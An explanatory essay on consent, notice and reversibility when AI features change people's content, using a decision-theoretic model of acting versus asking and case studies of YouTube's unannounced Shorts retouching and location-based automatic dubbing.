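# Consent and reversibility when AI features alter content people have made

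## What counts as altering someone's work, and when to act without asking

AI features in apps, online platforms and office software now change things that people have already made, for example by retouching video, dubbing speech into other languages, translating posts, rewriting headlines, restyling photographs and editing files. Often nobody asked for the change, because the company switched the feature on for everyone. A default alteration is a change that an AI feature makes to someone's content without a request. Some disputes about default alterations are legal, but most are about how a company should act on a guess about what people want, and who bears the consequences when the guess is wrong.

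Suppose a woman photographs her father at his seventieth birthday and posts the picture for her relatives. The app smooths his skin and brightens the room before anyone sees it. Several relatives like the result, but her father doesn't because he is proud of his wrinkles. She learns of the changes a week later, when her brother asks why she edited the photo.

### Four things a feature can change

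"The app altered her photo" could describe several different events, which differ in who can notice the change and what it takes to correct it.

An app might overwrite the original file in a user's library. If that file is the only copy, the user can't restore it. AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools that let them run commands or edit files, can do this kind of damage in any folder they have access to.

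The app might instead keep her file intact and send her relatives an altered version. The version an audience receives is the served copy, and it can differ from the stored original for routine reasons, as when a platform compresses a video for a slow connection. An app can also smooth skin in the served copy. If she checks her own library, she will find the original unchanged and may not know that her relatives see a retouched face.

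A feature can also leave the picture alone and change the words beside it, such as a title, caption or summary. If the app captions the birthday photo "Retirement party", her relatives will believe something false and will probably think she wrote the caption.

Finally, somebody else can make a new version. A cousin taps a button and the father becomes a cartoon pirate. The cousin requested this, so from his side it is ordinary use of a tool. But the platform offered her photo for others to alter by default, and neither she nor her father asked for that.

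European law offers one way to decide how big a change must be before it counts. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that software can detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exempt "standard editing" and other alterations that are not substantial, based on whether the change affects the meaning, style or intent of the content. Noise reduction, sharpening, spelling corrections and machine translation of text are exempt. Face replacement, synthetic speech in a particular person's voice, and paraphrase that goes beyond light polishing must be marked.

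The guidelines have already changed once on which edits need marking. The law firm Covington, summarising the May 2026 draft, listed translation and colouring black-and-white images among the substantive changes that would need marking, but the final July text exempts both. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), points out that the guidelines are nonbinding, so what needs marking may change again.

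These marking rules protect viewers, who should be able to find out that AI was involved, but they don't address whether the creator agreed to its use. The exempt edits include deleting backgrounds and blurring faces. A photographer who chose black and white, or who framed a shot for what stood behind the sitter, would be unlikely to consider such edits minor. For questions of consent, it makes more sense to count every unrequested change as an alteration, and to consider how serious the change is when judging the harm a mistake would do.

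### Whose agreement, and what counts as agreement

The creator has the most obvious claim to a say, since her name is on the post and people will assume she made whatever they see. The audience also has a claim, which sometimes conflicts with hers. A cousin in Lisbon may want the caption in Portuguese even if she didn't provide it, and turning on translation for himself changes only his copy. The father in the portrait made nothing and may not even use the app, but he has a claim because the face is his. His daughter's agreement to retouching does not obviously count as his consent.

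*Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023), a study of how voice assistants get permission to share data, draws on earlier work that lists five conditions for consent: it should be voluntary, informed, specific, revertible and unburdensome. The paper matches each condition to wording in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. For example, consent is revertible only if it is as easy to withdraw as to give. Amazon's Alexa assistant could collect a "yes" and still miss several of these conditions. According to earlier research the paper cites, Alexa's spoken permission requests allowed eight seconds for a reply, conveyed little information, and used different procedures for giving and withdrawing consent.

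An opt-in feature stays off until the person turns it on, while an opt-out feature runs until they turn it off. The difference matters for consent because people tend to keep the default setting. Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, reproduced in deceptive.design's *GDPR Recital 32*, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not constitute consent. By that standard, the company cannot infer the woman's wishes from a setting she never opened. But the GDPR governs only personal data, and consent is only one of six grounds for processing it. A company could try to defend its retouching under another, such as the performance of a contract.

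Many platforms do cite a contract. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) collects clauses that treat use of a service as acceptance of its terms. Meta tells anyone who disagrees with its terms not to use Facebook. Such acceptance may well be legally binding, but it fits the five conditions poorly, especially specificity, because a single sign-up has to cover personalised advertising, photo retouching and any feature the company releases later.

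Notice is a weaker requirement than consent. The company must tell a person about a change at a time and place where she will actually take it in, and give her the chance to object, but it does not have to wait for her answer. The European Commission has set a standard for a related duty, telling people they are dealing with an AI system, and its reasoning also applies well here. A disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough. Neither is a general statement that a website uses AI, because readers cannot tell from it which output came from the AI. The guidelines also warn of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that turn up everywhere, so a company cannot solve the problem by announcing everything.

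A change is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort, but restoring it may not undo the effects the change has already had. The app can restore the unsmoothed photo in a second, but the relatives will still have seen the smoothed one. The cartoon pirate is harder to undo because the cousin may have sent it to forty people, and deleting the platform's copy doesn't delete theirs.

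### Acting, asking or leaving alone

A feature that might improve someone's content can make the change, ask first, or do nothing. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out how to choose among these options in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a person had open in Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It used a text classifier that its developers had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct or save. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether she wanted help. Otherwise it did nothing.

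Horvitz's reasoning starts with four outcomes. The user either wants the service or does not, and in each case the software either acts or does not. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, weights the values by the probability that the user wants the service, and picks the option with the higher expected value. On a graph of expected value against that probability, acting and not acting are two straight lines, and the point where they cross is the threshold for action. Asking adds a third line. It is typically better than acting when the user does not want the service and worse when she does, so there are now two thresholds, and asking is best between them.

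A simplified version needs only four quantities. Let p be the probability that the person wants the change, b the gain if she does, c the cost of making the change if she does not, and d the cost of asking her. Take the untouched content as the zero point. Then the expected scores are:

- leaving alone: 0
- acting: pb − (1 − p)c
- asking: pb − d

Asking the user first has an expected value of pb − d. She wants the change with probability p, in which case she says yes and gains b. Otherwise she says no and loses nothing. Either way, she has to deal with the question, which subtracts d.

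Asking is better than leaving the work alone when pb − d > 0, that is, when p > d/b. Acting is better than asking when pb − (1 − p)c > pb − d, which simplifies to (1 − p)c < d, or p > 1 − d/c. As long as asking is best for some range of p, 1 − d/c is the action threshold, the probability above which making the change is better than both asking and doing nothing.

The gain b cancels out of the comparison between acting and asking, because someone who wants the change gets it either way. So a company cannot justify skipping the question by pointing out how good its feature is. Skipping it is justified only if asking is burdensome or mistakes do little harm.

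Suppose b = 1 and d = 0.1, so that asking is a tenth as bad as a welcome change is good. Asking is then better than leaving the work alone when p is above 0.1. If an unwanted change is easy to undo, say c = 0.25, the threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6, so a feature that is right about two people in three may go ahead. If the harm is permanent and c = 9, the threshold is 1 − 0.1/9, or about 0.99.

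That is a strong case for reversibility, provided that people notice the change. Suppose the change can be undone, but half the people who did not want it never find out, and for them the harm is permanent. The average harm of an unwanted change is then 4.625, the mean of 0.25 and 9, and the threshold is about 0.98. That is only about one percentage point lower than if the change could not be undone. The table gives the threshold for other rates of noticing.

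| Unwanted changes that people notice and undo | Cost c | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 9 in 10 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Half | 4.63 | 0.98 |
| None | 9 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit comes at the top of the table. Patchy notice helps very little, so a company that wants to rely on its undo button has to make sure that nearly everyone with a reason to press it knows about the change. The figures depend on how bad the permanent harm is, and the whole column falls if the harm is trivial.

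Recent work on AI assistants supports the top row. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant, REVOIR, that compares the expected values of asking and acting before it makes each move. They tested it on ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting the corrections. Every other method in that comparison needed more. The simulated user normally read each answer and objected if it was wrong, which is about the best notice a system can give. A creator is much less able to object when her relatives receive a served copy that she never sees.

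The same experiments give little reason to expect that a capable model will work this out unprompted. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning models think for longer, the models generally asked fewer clarifying questions. They seemed to use the extra thinking to compose a better answer to a question they might have misread.

### Where the numbers come from

The probability p is usually a guess from a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the fact that matters. For example, developers can't easily observe which languages a person understands, so they use where her internet connection appears to be. *Language Detection*, by engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr, describes two problems with this. Location databases contain mistakes and outdated entries, and travellers who arrive in a new country may find a familiar site in a language they cannot read. Google, in *Managing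 multi-regional and multilingual sites*, tells site owners not to redirect visitors automatically based on a guess about their language, and to offer links to the other versions.

W3C's *Is it a good idea to use the HTTP Accept-Language header* gives an example in which a browser reports that its user prefers German, and the site has to pick a currency. Most German speakers live in Germany or Austria, so the site picks the euro. This is wrong for the German-speaking Swiss, who make up about 5.4% of German speakers, or just over five million people. The p defined above is therefore about 0.95, which meets the 0.6 threshold for changes that are easy to undo but not the 0.98 threshold for changes that half the people don't notice.

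Even a guess that is right for 95% of people is wrong for the same Swiss users on every visit, unless the site lets them correct it and remembers the correction. W3C recommends doing both, and says it is a lot simpler to ask users.

The burden of asking varies, just as p does. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies one person who oversees several AI agents at once, and counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the work separately. It proves that no rule that considers each task in isolation can be optimal in general, because a question from one agent may hold up a more urgent question from another. The agents can also search existing records for the answer before asking, an option the simple formula doesn't include. A photo app could do something similar by checking whether the woman has ever kept a smoothed portrait, though this would only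 replace one proxy with a better one.

Asking separately about every photo would surely drive users mad, as companies often argue. If the burden of asking were above 0.2 in the easy-undo example, asking would never be the best course, and the feature should act whenever p exceeded 0.2. But if one answer from the woman holds for the next hundred photos, the burden per photo drops from 0.1 to 0.001. The feature should then act without asking only when p exceeds 0.996, rather than 0.6, even though undoing is easy. Companies therefore have a weak excuse for not asking at the start when a feature will alter everything a person uploads.

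Some people will not answer at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) criticises Horvitz's model for making no allowance for a reply that comes late or never. Suppose that half of all people ignore the question, whether or not they want the change, and that the software then leaves their content alone. Asking now scores only half of pb, minus d, which strengthens the case for acting. With easy undo, acting is best when p is above 0.2, and there is no longer a range where asking is best. With permanent harm, the threshold for acting falls from 0.99 to about 0.94, so the software still has to be nearly sure that the person wants the change.

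*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the analysis from three options to any number by drawing a line for each and choosing the one that is highest at the current value of p. One useful option to add is doing part of the task and leaving the rest to the user. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a likely week and let the user take over. For the birthday photo, the feature could put a smoothed version next to the original and publish neither until she picks one.

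### What the calculation leaves out

The formula has a single value each for p, b, c and d, which assumes that the same person wants the change, benefits from it, is harmed by it and answers the question. That was nearly true of LookOut, since the user's own calendar was at stake, but the birthday photo affects several parties differently. The relatives may gain, the father loses, his daughter takes the blame, and the company perhaps gets a little more time spent in its app.

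Adding up everyone's gains and losses does not solve this problem. If a million viewers of a popular photo each gain a hundred-thousandth of a unit from smoother skin, their total of 10 outweighs a harm of 9 to the man in the picture. Few people would conclude that his objection no longer counts. Consent works as a veto over certain changes, no matter how many people would benefit from them. Horvitz was not trying to capture this. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which builds on his work, makes authority and consent central and notes that they were not the main object of mixed-initiative research. Adding up gains and losses is best kept for changes that the people concerned have already left to someone's discretion, or that are so hard to notice that a veto would be silly.

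Someone also has to choose the values honestly. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly, so the people who picked the numbers would also live with the mistakes. A platform picks them for everyone, and it has a reason to rate the harm of an unwanted change low and the nuisance of asking high. Suppose it enters 0.25 for that harm where the creator would have entered 9. At p = 0.8, the feature goes ahead because 0.8 is above its threshold of 0.6. By the creator's own values, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so she would have been better off if the app had left her photo alone.

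## YouTube's unannounced retouching of Shorts

In the summer of 2025, YouTube retouched some of the videos on Shorts, its feed of brief vertical clips, without telling the people who had posted them. The creators still had their own files, but the copies YouTube showed viewers had harder edges and smoother skin.

People noticed the changes before YouTube said anything about them. On 27 June a Reddit user compared screenshots of one Short at different resolutions and argued that AI was adding and removing details, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). Rick Beato, a music YouTuber with more than five million subscribers, thought his hair looked strange in a recent video. He told the BBC, in an interview that PPC Land quotes, that the closer he looked, the more he seemed to be wearing makeup.

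Beato's friend Rhett Shull, a guitarist with about 750,000 subscribers, compared two copies of a clip he had posted to both YouTube and Instagram. Windows Central's *It just looks wrong* describes his 15 August video, in which he points to the guitar's pickup, the strings that cross it, the wrinkles in his shirt and the details of his hair. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) reports that he also showed retouched Shorts from Beato and other large channels, including Vlogbrothers and Rhett & Link. Instagram processes uploads too, so a difference between two copies doesn't prove which platform caused it, but YouTube settled that question five days later.

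On 20 August, an X user asked Rene Ritchie, YouTube's head of editorial and creator liaison, whether the company was upscaling Shorts with AI. Ritchie said it was not, but confirmed an experiment on "select" Shorts that used "traditional machine learning technology" to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity". The BBC reported on the experiment on 24 August, and YouTube did not answer its question about whether creators would be able to refuse. Two days later, Ritchie posted that an opt-out was coming. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* reproduces the post.

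54 days passed between the Reddit post and the confirmation. YouTube has not disclosed how many videos it changed. The Atlantic's *YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'* (2025) says that nobody outside the company knew whether every viewer got the retouched version. If only some did, a creator could have checked her own Short, seen nothing wrong and concluded that the complaints were mistaken.

Not everyone affected was angry. Beato later praised YouTube as a company that is always experimenting, and said it had changed his life.

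### What the processing does to a frame

A video frame is a grid of pixels. Leaving colour aside, each pixel is a number for brightness, commonly from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

Denoising removes random variation between neighbouring pixels, which is most noticeable in dim light. The simplest method replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, because random errors partly cancel out. If four neighbouring pixels on a man's cheek read 146, 154, 147 and 153, averaging brings them all close to 150. But those numbers could be the same whether the variation came from the camera's sensor or the man's pores, so the software removes both and his skin starts to look like plastic. Better denoisers compare similar patches or successive frames, or use a neural network, but they can still mistake real detail for noise.

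Noise is a reasonable sign of poor quality in most phone clips, but some creators add it deliberately. The Atlantic describes an artist called Mr. Bravo, who runs his work through a video cassette recorder to give it a grainy 1980s look. He complained that his videos now looked completely different from what he had uploaded.

Sharpening exaggerates edges. A standard technique blurs a copy of the frame, subtracts the copy from the frame to isolate the fine detail, and adds that detail back. Take a row of six pixels that crosses an edge:

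- original: 100, 100, 100, 200, 200, 200
- blurred, using averages of three: 100, 100, 133, 167, 200, 200
- detail, original minus blurred: 0, 0, −33, 33, 0, 0
- sharpened, original plus detail: 100, 100, 67, 233, 200, 200

The jump at the edge has grown from 100 to 166, with a dark line on one side and a bright line on the other. Creases in a shirt stand out after sharpening because they are edges too. If the software denoises before sharpening, flat areas lose their texture while outlines get harder. Shull called the result on his face "an oil painting effect".

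Deblurring involves the most guesswork. Poor focus or movement mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and many different sharp pictures would give the same blurred one. If only the average of two pixels remains, say 150, the originals could have been 150 and 150, or 100 and 200. Developers typically train a neural network on sharp images and blurred copies of them, and it uses the patterns it learned to choose among the possibilities, so it tends to fill in what usually belongs there.

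Ears are difficult for the network because they have faint, curved ridges packed into a small area, often half under hair. Putting a ridge slightly in the wrong place changes the ear's shape, and if the ridge's position varies from frame to frame, the ear seems to move. Windows Central reported ears that changed shape as a video played. YouTube gave The Atlantic no technical detail beyond Ritchie's general description, so this explanation covers how such faults usually arise and may not apply to any particular Short.

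### The argument about words

Ritchie's denials depended on how he defined two terms. He said generative AI typically refers to technologies such as transformers and large language models. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters Creators' Vision Without Permission* quotes a post in which he described upscaling as taking video at one resolution, such as 480p (480 rows of pixels per frame), and making it look good at a higher one, such as 1080p. He may well have been right to deny upscaling, since software can smooth and sharpen a frame without adding pixels.

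His definition of generative AI is less useful because it sorts programs by how engineers built them, while the creators were complaining about invented detail. The Atlantic notes that the term has no strict technical definition, that many image generators work by refining a very noisy picture until it is clear, and that an AI upscaler can apply the same process to an existing picture. That could explain why people thought the Shorts looked AI-generated. It doesn't show that YouTube used such a model, because denoising software is decades older than these generators and can leave much the same plastic finish.

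Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that machine learning is a subfield of AI and that YouTube had chosen the term "machine learning" to obscure this, though the motive is his guess. Jacobs reports in *YouTube confirms AI alterations to Shorts, raising concerns among creators* that Woolley also asked what happens if people learn that companies edit content without even telling those who made it, a concern that applies whatever technology YouTube used. The X user who had first questioned Ritchie said he felt he was being told that something that looked like AI was really something else.

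Shull would have had the same grievance if YouTube employees had retouched his face by hand, but the AI look added another harm. He expected viewers to think that he was using AI to make his videos, that someone had deepfaked him, or that he was cutting corners. PPC Land reports that some YouTubers' audiences did mistake their videos for AI-generated ones. Because YouTube already required creators to label synthetically altered material, a creator with nothing to label could appear to be breaking the rule.

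YouTube has a fair point that no upload reaches viewers untouched. As Tubefilter explains, the company routinely re-encodes and compresses videos so that they play at different resolutions, and compression can also wipe out pores and film grain. But an encoder is designed to keep the video as close to the upload as the available data allows, while an enhancer is designed to improve on the upload, and what counts as an improvement is a matter of taste.

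### The comparison with phone cameras

Ritchie compared the processing to what a modern smartphone does when it records a video. Woolley replied that phone owners can choose which features to turn on.

That reply is only partly right. In 2018, new iPhones automatically smoothed people's skin, which Apple later called a bug and reversed (Koskie, 2025, *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*). According to Jacobs, Samsung did not confirm that its phones used AI on pictures of the Moon until people accused it of faking them. Few phone owners have chosen a denoising method. Phones and YouTube are therefore more alike in who chooses the processing than Woolley suggests.

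Phone processing and YouTube's retouching differ much more in whether the creator could see the result before posting. TechRadar notes that a phone processes the picture before its owner looks at it. If she dislikes what it did to her face, she can delete the clip or film it again, and if she posts it, she has accepted the picture. YouTube changed videos that their creators had already checked and approved. A creator could catch the change only by comparing the public version with her own file, which hardly anyone has a reason to do. Because most phones had already denoised the clip, YouTube was often retouching a picture that its creator had already seen retouched and liked.

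### What creators and viewers can now refuse

On 29 October 2025, YouTube announced Super Resolution, a feature that counts as upscaling even by Ritchie's definition. It uses AI to make higher-resolution versions of videos uploaded below 1080p. In Android Authority's example, a 480p upload can gain 720p and 1080p versions, each labelled "Super resolution" in the player's menu. The feature covers phones, the web and televisions, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025).

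This time YouTube explained the change at the outset. In *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, it promised to keep the original file and resolution, let viewers choose either version, and give creators a clear way to opt out. A viewer who thinks a face looks odd can switch to the original upload and check, which was impossible with the Shorts.

YouTube has since given creators a broader setting. According to its help page, *Video & audio quality enhancements*, YouTube may automatically adjust brightness, colour, sharpness, resolution and sound when it expects this to improve the viewing experience. Creators can untick one box for visual changes and another for audio in their channel settings, but only on a computer, even though YouTube's users often film and upload on a phone. The setting applies only to future uploads, and a viewer's accessibility settings may override it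 in some cases.

For a video that YouTube has already altered, these controls do the following:

| Control | Who can use it | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Quality menu in the player | Each viewer | The uploaded resolution in place of Super Resolution, for that viewer |
| Stable volume and Voice boost switches | Each viewer | Sound without those two effects, for that viewer |
| Boxes in the channel settings | The creator, on a computer | Nothing, because they cover only later uploads |
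| Deleting the video and uploading it again with the boxes unticked | The creator | A version without default enhancements, at a new web address |

The page mentions no viewer switch for brightness, colour or sharpness, and Shull had complained about over-sharpening. Only the last row would help a creator in his position today. According to YouTube's *Replace or delete your video*, creators can't swap in a new file under the old address, so this remedy breaks every existing link to the video and loses its comments and view count.

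YouTube gave creators more control when it launched an online editor in 2011. They could stabilise a shaky video or boost its colours, and go back to the original if they disliked the result. Gregg (2011) explains in *Edit your videos with YouTube* that an edited video kept its address, comments and view count, although edited versions of videos with more than 1,000 views had to be saved as new videos. Since creators could undo edits they had chosen, it would make sense for changes they hadn't asked for to be at least as easy to undo.

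Limiting the setting to future uploads is also hard to reconcile with how YouTube promoted Super Resolution. In its October announcement, YouTube promised creators "complete control over their library", and its *The latest news we announced in October* said the feature would make an "entire back catalog shine", with an option to opt out. The feature was meant for people with, say, ten years of 480p videos, but the setting on the help page doesn't cover videos they have already uploaded. YouTube may have another route for old videos, but the page doesn't mention one. The obstacle is unlikely to be technical, since the company keeps the originals and already serves them to any viewer who asks.

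The visual box covers colour, sharpening and upscaling together, so a creator who would welcome a higher resolution can't accept upscaling and refuse the rest. If she refuses, viewers may lose the option of using Super Resolution or Stable volume on her channel.

Accessibility is the best reason not to give creators the final say over changes to their videos. A viewer who is hard of hearing may need clearer speech to follow a video, and a platform can make that change without altering the video for anyone else. The same reasoning doesn't justify smoothing a face for everyone. YouTube's dubbing of speech into other languages is a harder case, because it can help viewers who would otherwise understand nothing.

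### Why the retouching may be lawful

Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), creators keep ownership of their videos but license YouTube to reproduce them, distribute them and "prepare derivative works" (new works based on the old ones). The licence covers any use connected with the service or YouTube's business. A retouched Short easily fits that wording, and Koskie thinks YouTube was probably within its legal rights.

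The wording was already in the terms in 2006, when YouTube (2006) told users that it needed the right to syndicate their videos so that other websites could embed them. Nobody who accepted the clause then could have been thinking of AI retouching. The wording is also not unusually harsh. *Clause 24*, from the Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School, describes an older version as neither the best nor the worst the center has seen.

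A creator might have a stronger claim under another part of the contract, which promises reasonable advance notice of "material changes that negatively impact your use of the Service", except in urgent cases. She could argue that YouTube broke that promise by secretly altering her videos. YouTube could answer that light sharpening is neither material nor negative, and the outcome would then depend on how bad her video looked. Even if she won, she might not receive much money, because the terms cap YouTube's liability at the greater of $500 and what it paid her in the previous twelve months. They also bar claims brought more than a year after the cause of action arose, and that year has probably run out for the Shorts of summer 2025.

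Authors have a moral right of integrity under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. It lets them object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification of a work that would harm their honour or reputation. They keep this right even after they transfer their economic rights, such as the right to sell copies, so a licence to make derivative works doesn't automatically end it.

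Countries differ on whether an author may waive moral rights. When states added Article 6bis to the Berne Convention in 1928, the French delegation wanted to make these rights inalienable, but the text guarantees only that they survive a transfer of copyright. YouTube's 2023 terms contain no waiver of moral rights.

That hardly matters in the United States, where the right barely exists. The country joined the convention in 1989, and a year later Congress passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, which protects paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some exhibition photographs, in single copies or signed editions of up to 200. The act excludes films and other audiovisual works, so it does not cover Shorts. American creators have sometimes stopped unwanted edits by other means. In 1976, a federal appeals court sided with Monty Python against ABC, which had cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute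 programme. The group won largely because its contract had not allowed such cuts, but YouTube's terms do allow changes.

European countries go further, but the European Union has not harmonised moral rights, so the outcome depends on where the creator sues. British law largely follows the Berne test and lets authors waive the right in writing. French law makes the right inalienable and doesn't require proof of harm to reputation. In 1991 France's highest civil court ruled for the American director John Huston's heirs, who had objected to a French channel showing a colourised version of his black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*. An American company owned the copyright, and American law would not have helped the heirs. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines exempt colourising from AI marking, so an edit can be too minor to need a label and still violate the author's rights.

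Mr. Bravo would have a reasonable case in France, because he chose the grain in his videos as deliberately as Huston chose black and white. Shull's case would be harder to make. He would first have to show that a clip of himself playing guitar is an original work, and then that slightly smoother skin is a serious enough change. But his complaint was always about his reputation, which is part of the Berne test. In a British court he would need evidence that viewers thought less of him, and he could start with comments accusing him of using AI.

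## Automatic dubbing and translation: using location to guess language

YouTube's automatic dubbing adds a translated soundtrack to a video. A man in Hamburg who opens an American cooking video may hear a synthetic voice explaining the recipe in German, until he finds the player's menu and switches back to the cook's voice. The dub may be his only way to follow the recipe if he speaks no English, but if he does, he would probably rather hear the cook. YouTube chooses which soundtrack to play first by guessing which languages he understands, and for a while it seems to have based that guess on the location of his internet connection.

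### How a video gets a second soundtrack

Commercial dubbing systems still follow four steps that Amazon researchers set out in 2020, as Rijo explains in *Explaining auto dubbing* (2026). The first is to transcribe the speech. On YouTube, transcription depends on the language the creator has declared for the video, and a wrong setting leads to mistranslated dubs.

Next, the software translates the transcript, and each new sentence has to take about as long to say as the original. If an English sentence lasts three seconds and a natural German translation would last four and a half, the software can look for a shorter translation, which may lose some of the meaning, or read out the full one at 1.5 times the normal speed.

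A synthetic voice then reads the translation, and the software mixes that voice with the music and background noise from the original. YouTube publishes the result as an extra track and picks which track each viewer hears first. People can step in at these points:

| Step | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|
| Transcription | The creator, by declaring the right language |
| Translation | Nobody directly, because creators can read a dub's transcript but can't edit the dub |
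| Synthetic voice | The creator, by uploading a dub of her own |
| Publication | The creator, if she has switched to manual review; otherwise YouTube publishes |
| Choice of track | YouTube at first, then the viewer |

Errors from the early steps are hard to spot later. If the software transcribes "thyme" as "time", the German voice will pronounce the wrong word perfectly. The automatic subtitles don't help viewers check for such errors because, according to heise online's *YouTube auto-dubbing*, a critical review from Germany, they repeat whatever the dub says.

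### What creators have agreed to

Dubbing is on by default for eligible creators, and YouTube publishes the dubs without review unless the creator has asked to check them first. According to Google's help page for creators, *Use automatic dubbing*, YouTube may also dub videos uploaded earlier. YouTube does not dub videos that are longer than two hours, have little or no speech, or have speech so fast that the dub would be unlistenable.

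Creators have better controls over dubbing than YouTube gave them over retouched Shorts. They can turn dubbing off for the whole channel from a phone. On a computer, they can also withdraw or delete the dub in a single language, and the video keeps its address and comments. A creator who discovers a bad dub can remove it within minutes, although people who already heard it won't know she did.

Creators have difficulty discovering a bad dub. YouTube dubs English into 20 languages, so a ten-minute English video can produce 200 minutes of dubbed speech. YouTube advises creators to have someone who understands the target language listen to each dub, but very few people have friends who can cover Tamil, Polish and Indonesian. Manual review lets a creator hold back a dub, but for most languages she can't tell whether she should. YouTube may also regenerate dubs later to improve them, so the version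 she checked may not be the one her viewers hear.

heise online was surprised at how few creators switch the feature off. It suggests that they either don't know how bad the dubs are or hope to gain viewers who don't speak their language. People also tend to keep whatever setting they start with, so the millions of channels that use dubbing can't tell us how many creators wanted it.

Meta's dubbing for Facebook and Instagram videos is opt-in for creators, even though it changes more than YouTube's usually does. It clones the creator's voice and can alter their lips to match. YouTube has moved towards the same result with a feature called expressive speech, which copies the original speaker's pitch and intonation, and a pilot of lip syncing, which alters the speaker's mouth. YouTube requires creators to tick a separate box for lip syncing, but it doesn't ask before dubbing their videos into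 another language with a new voice.

### What heise online found

PPC Land (2025) reported in April that viewers using the early version could change the soundtrack of one video at a time but couldn't turn dubbing off across YouTube. A Brazilian who constantly watched videos in English complained of having to switch back from Portuguese every time. The only general workaround was to set all of YouTube to English.

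heise online tried to find out what triggered the German track. It concluded that neither the language and location settings in YouTube nor the language of the computer's operating system made a difference. YouTube appeared to rely entirely on the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and gives a rough idea of where it is. Some users had told heise online that switching to the original once was enough to make the choice stick, but in its own tests the dubbing came back. Paying for a premium subscription didn't help either.

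YouTube has given different accounts of how it chooses a viewer's language. PPC Land reported that in July 2025 YouTube's support team told a user in Poland that it matched languages to viewers using their language settings, their location and what they had recently watched. By February 2026, YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* mentioned only watch history as the basis for the default.

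These accounts may each have been accurate at different times, because heise online tested the feature when it was new and YouTube could have changed its method afterwards. YouTube may also have fallen back on location when it had little other information about a viewer's language. Outside tests can't reveal how YouTube weighs all its signals, but heise online's tests did show that a viewer could set his language in the obvious place and still hear the wrong one.

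### Why a country is a poor guide to a person's languages

An IP address says something about where a person is, and YouTube needs to know what he understands. The two come apart for several large groups:

- Bilingual people understand the original as well as the language of the country they live in.
- Migrants may understand the original better than the dub. A Nigerian engineer who has just moved to Munich would lose an English video he could follow and get a German one he couldn't.
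- Travellers change country without changing languages.
- People who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through a server elsewhere, seem to be wherever that server is.

Many countries also have no single language to guess. A viewer with a Belgian address may speak Dutch or French, and the address is probably little help in guessing whether he also speaks English.

In heise online's tests, YouTube fell short of the advice Google gives website owners. Google tells them not to redirect visitors based on a guess at their language, and cautions that targeting by location "isn't an exact science". It also warns that a poor or artificial-sounding translation can harm how people see a site, a concern creators could also raise about their channels.

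How often the guess fails depends on the video's language as well as the viewer's country. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in Germany open an English video, and 70 of them understand English and want the original. The probability p that a viewer wants the dub is then 0.3. With the values used earlier for changes that are easy to undo, a feature should act without asking only when p is above 0.6.

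The total for all 100 viewers adds 1 for each welcome dub and subtracts 0.25 for each unwelcome dub and 0.1 for each question.

- Playing only the original scores 0.
- Dubbing for everyone scores 30 − 70 × 0.25 = 12.5.
- Asking everyone scores 30 − 100 × 0.1 = 20.

Dubbing by default is better than having no dub, which counts in YouTube's favour, but asking is better still. YouTube wouldn't have to ask at every video. If one answer covered the next hundred videos, asking would score 29.9.

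Surveys suggest that 70 is a reasonable guess for such an audience. In the European Commission's 2012 Eurobarometer survey on languages, 56% of people in Germany said they could hold a conversation in English. In the 2024 edition, the figure was 47% for the whole European Union and about 70% for people aged 15 to 24. These are people's own estimates, and holding a conversation is a different skill from following a video. But going by the 2012 figure, even if the video's viewers were a random sample of people in Germany, at most 44 in 100 would lack English, and p would still be well short of 0.6.

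Even accurate statistics about a country's population can be misleading about who watches an English video, because people who understand English are more likely to open it. Suppose 56 in 100 people in the country understand English and are four times as likely as the rest to click. There will then be 56 × 4 = 224 viewers who understand the video for every 44 who don't, so English speakers make up about 84% of the audience. If all of them want the original, at most 16% of viewers want the dub. Counting each wanted dub as 1 and each unwanted dub as −0.25, dubbing for 100 viewers scores at best 16 − 84 × 0.25 = −5, which makes dubbing by default worse than offering no dub.

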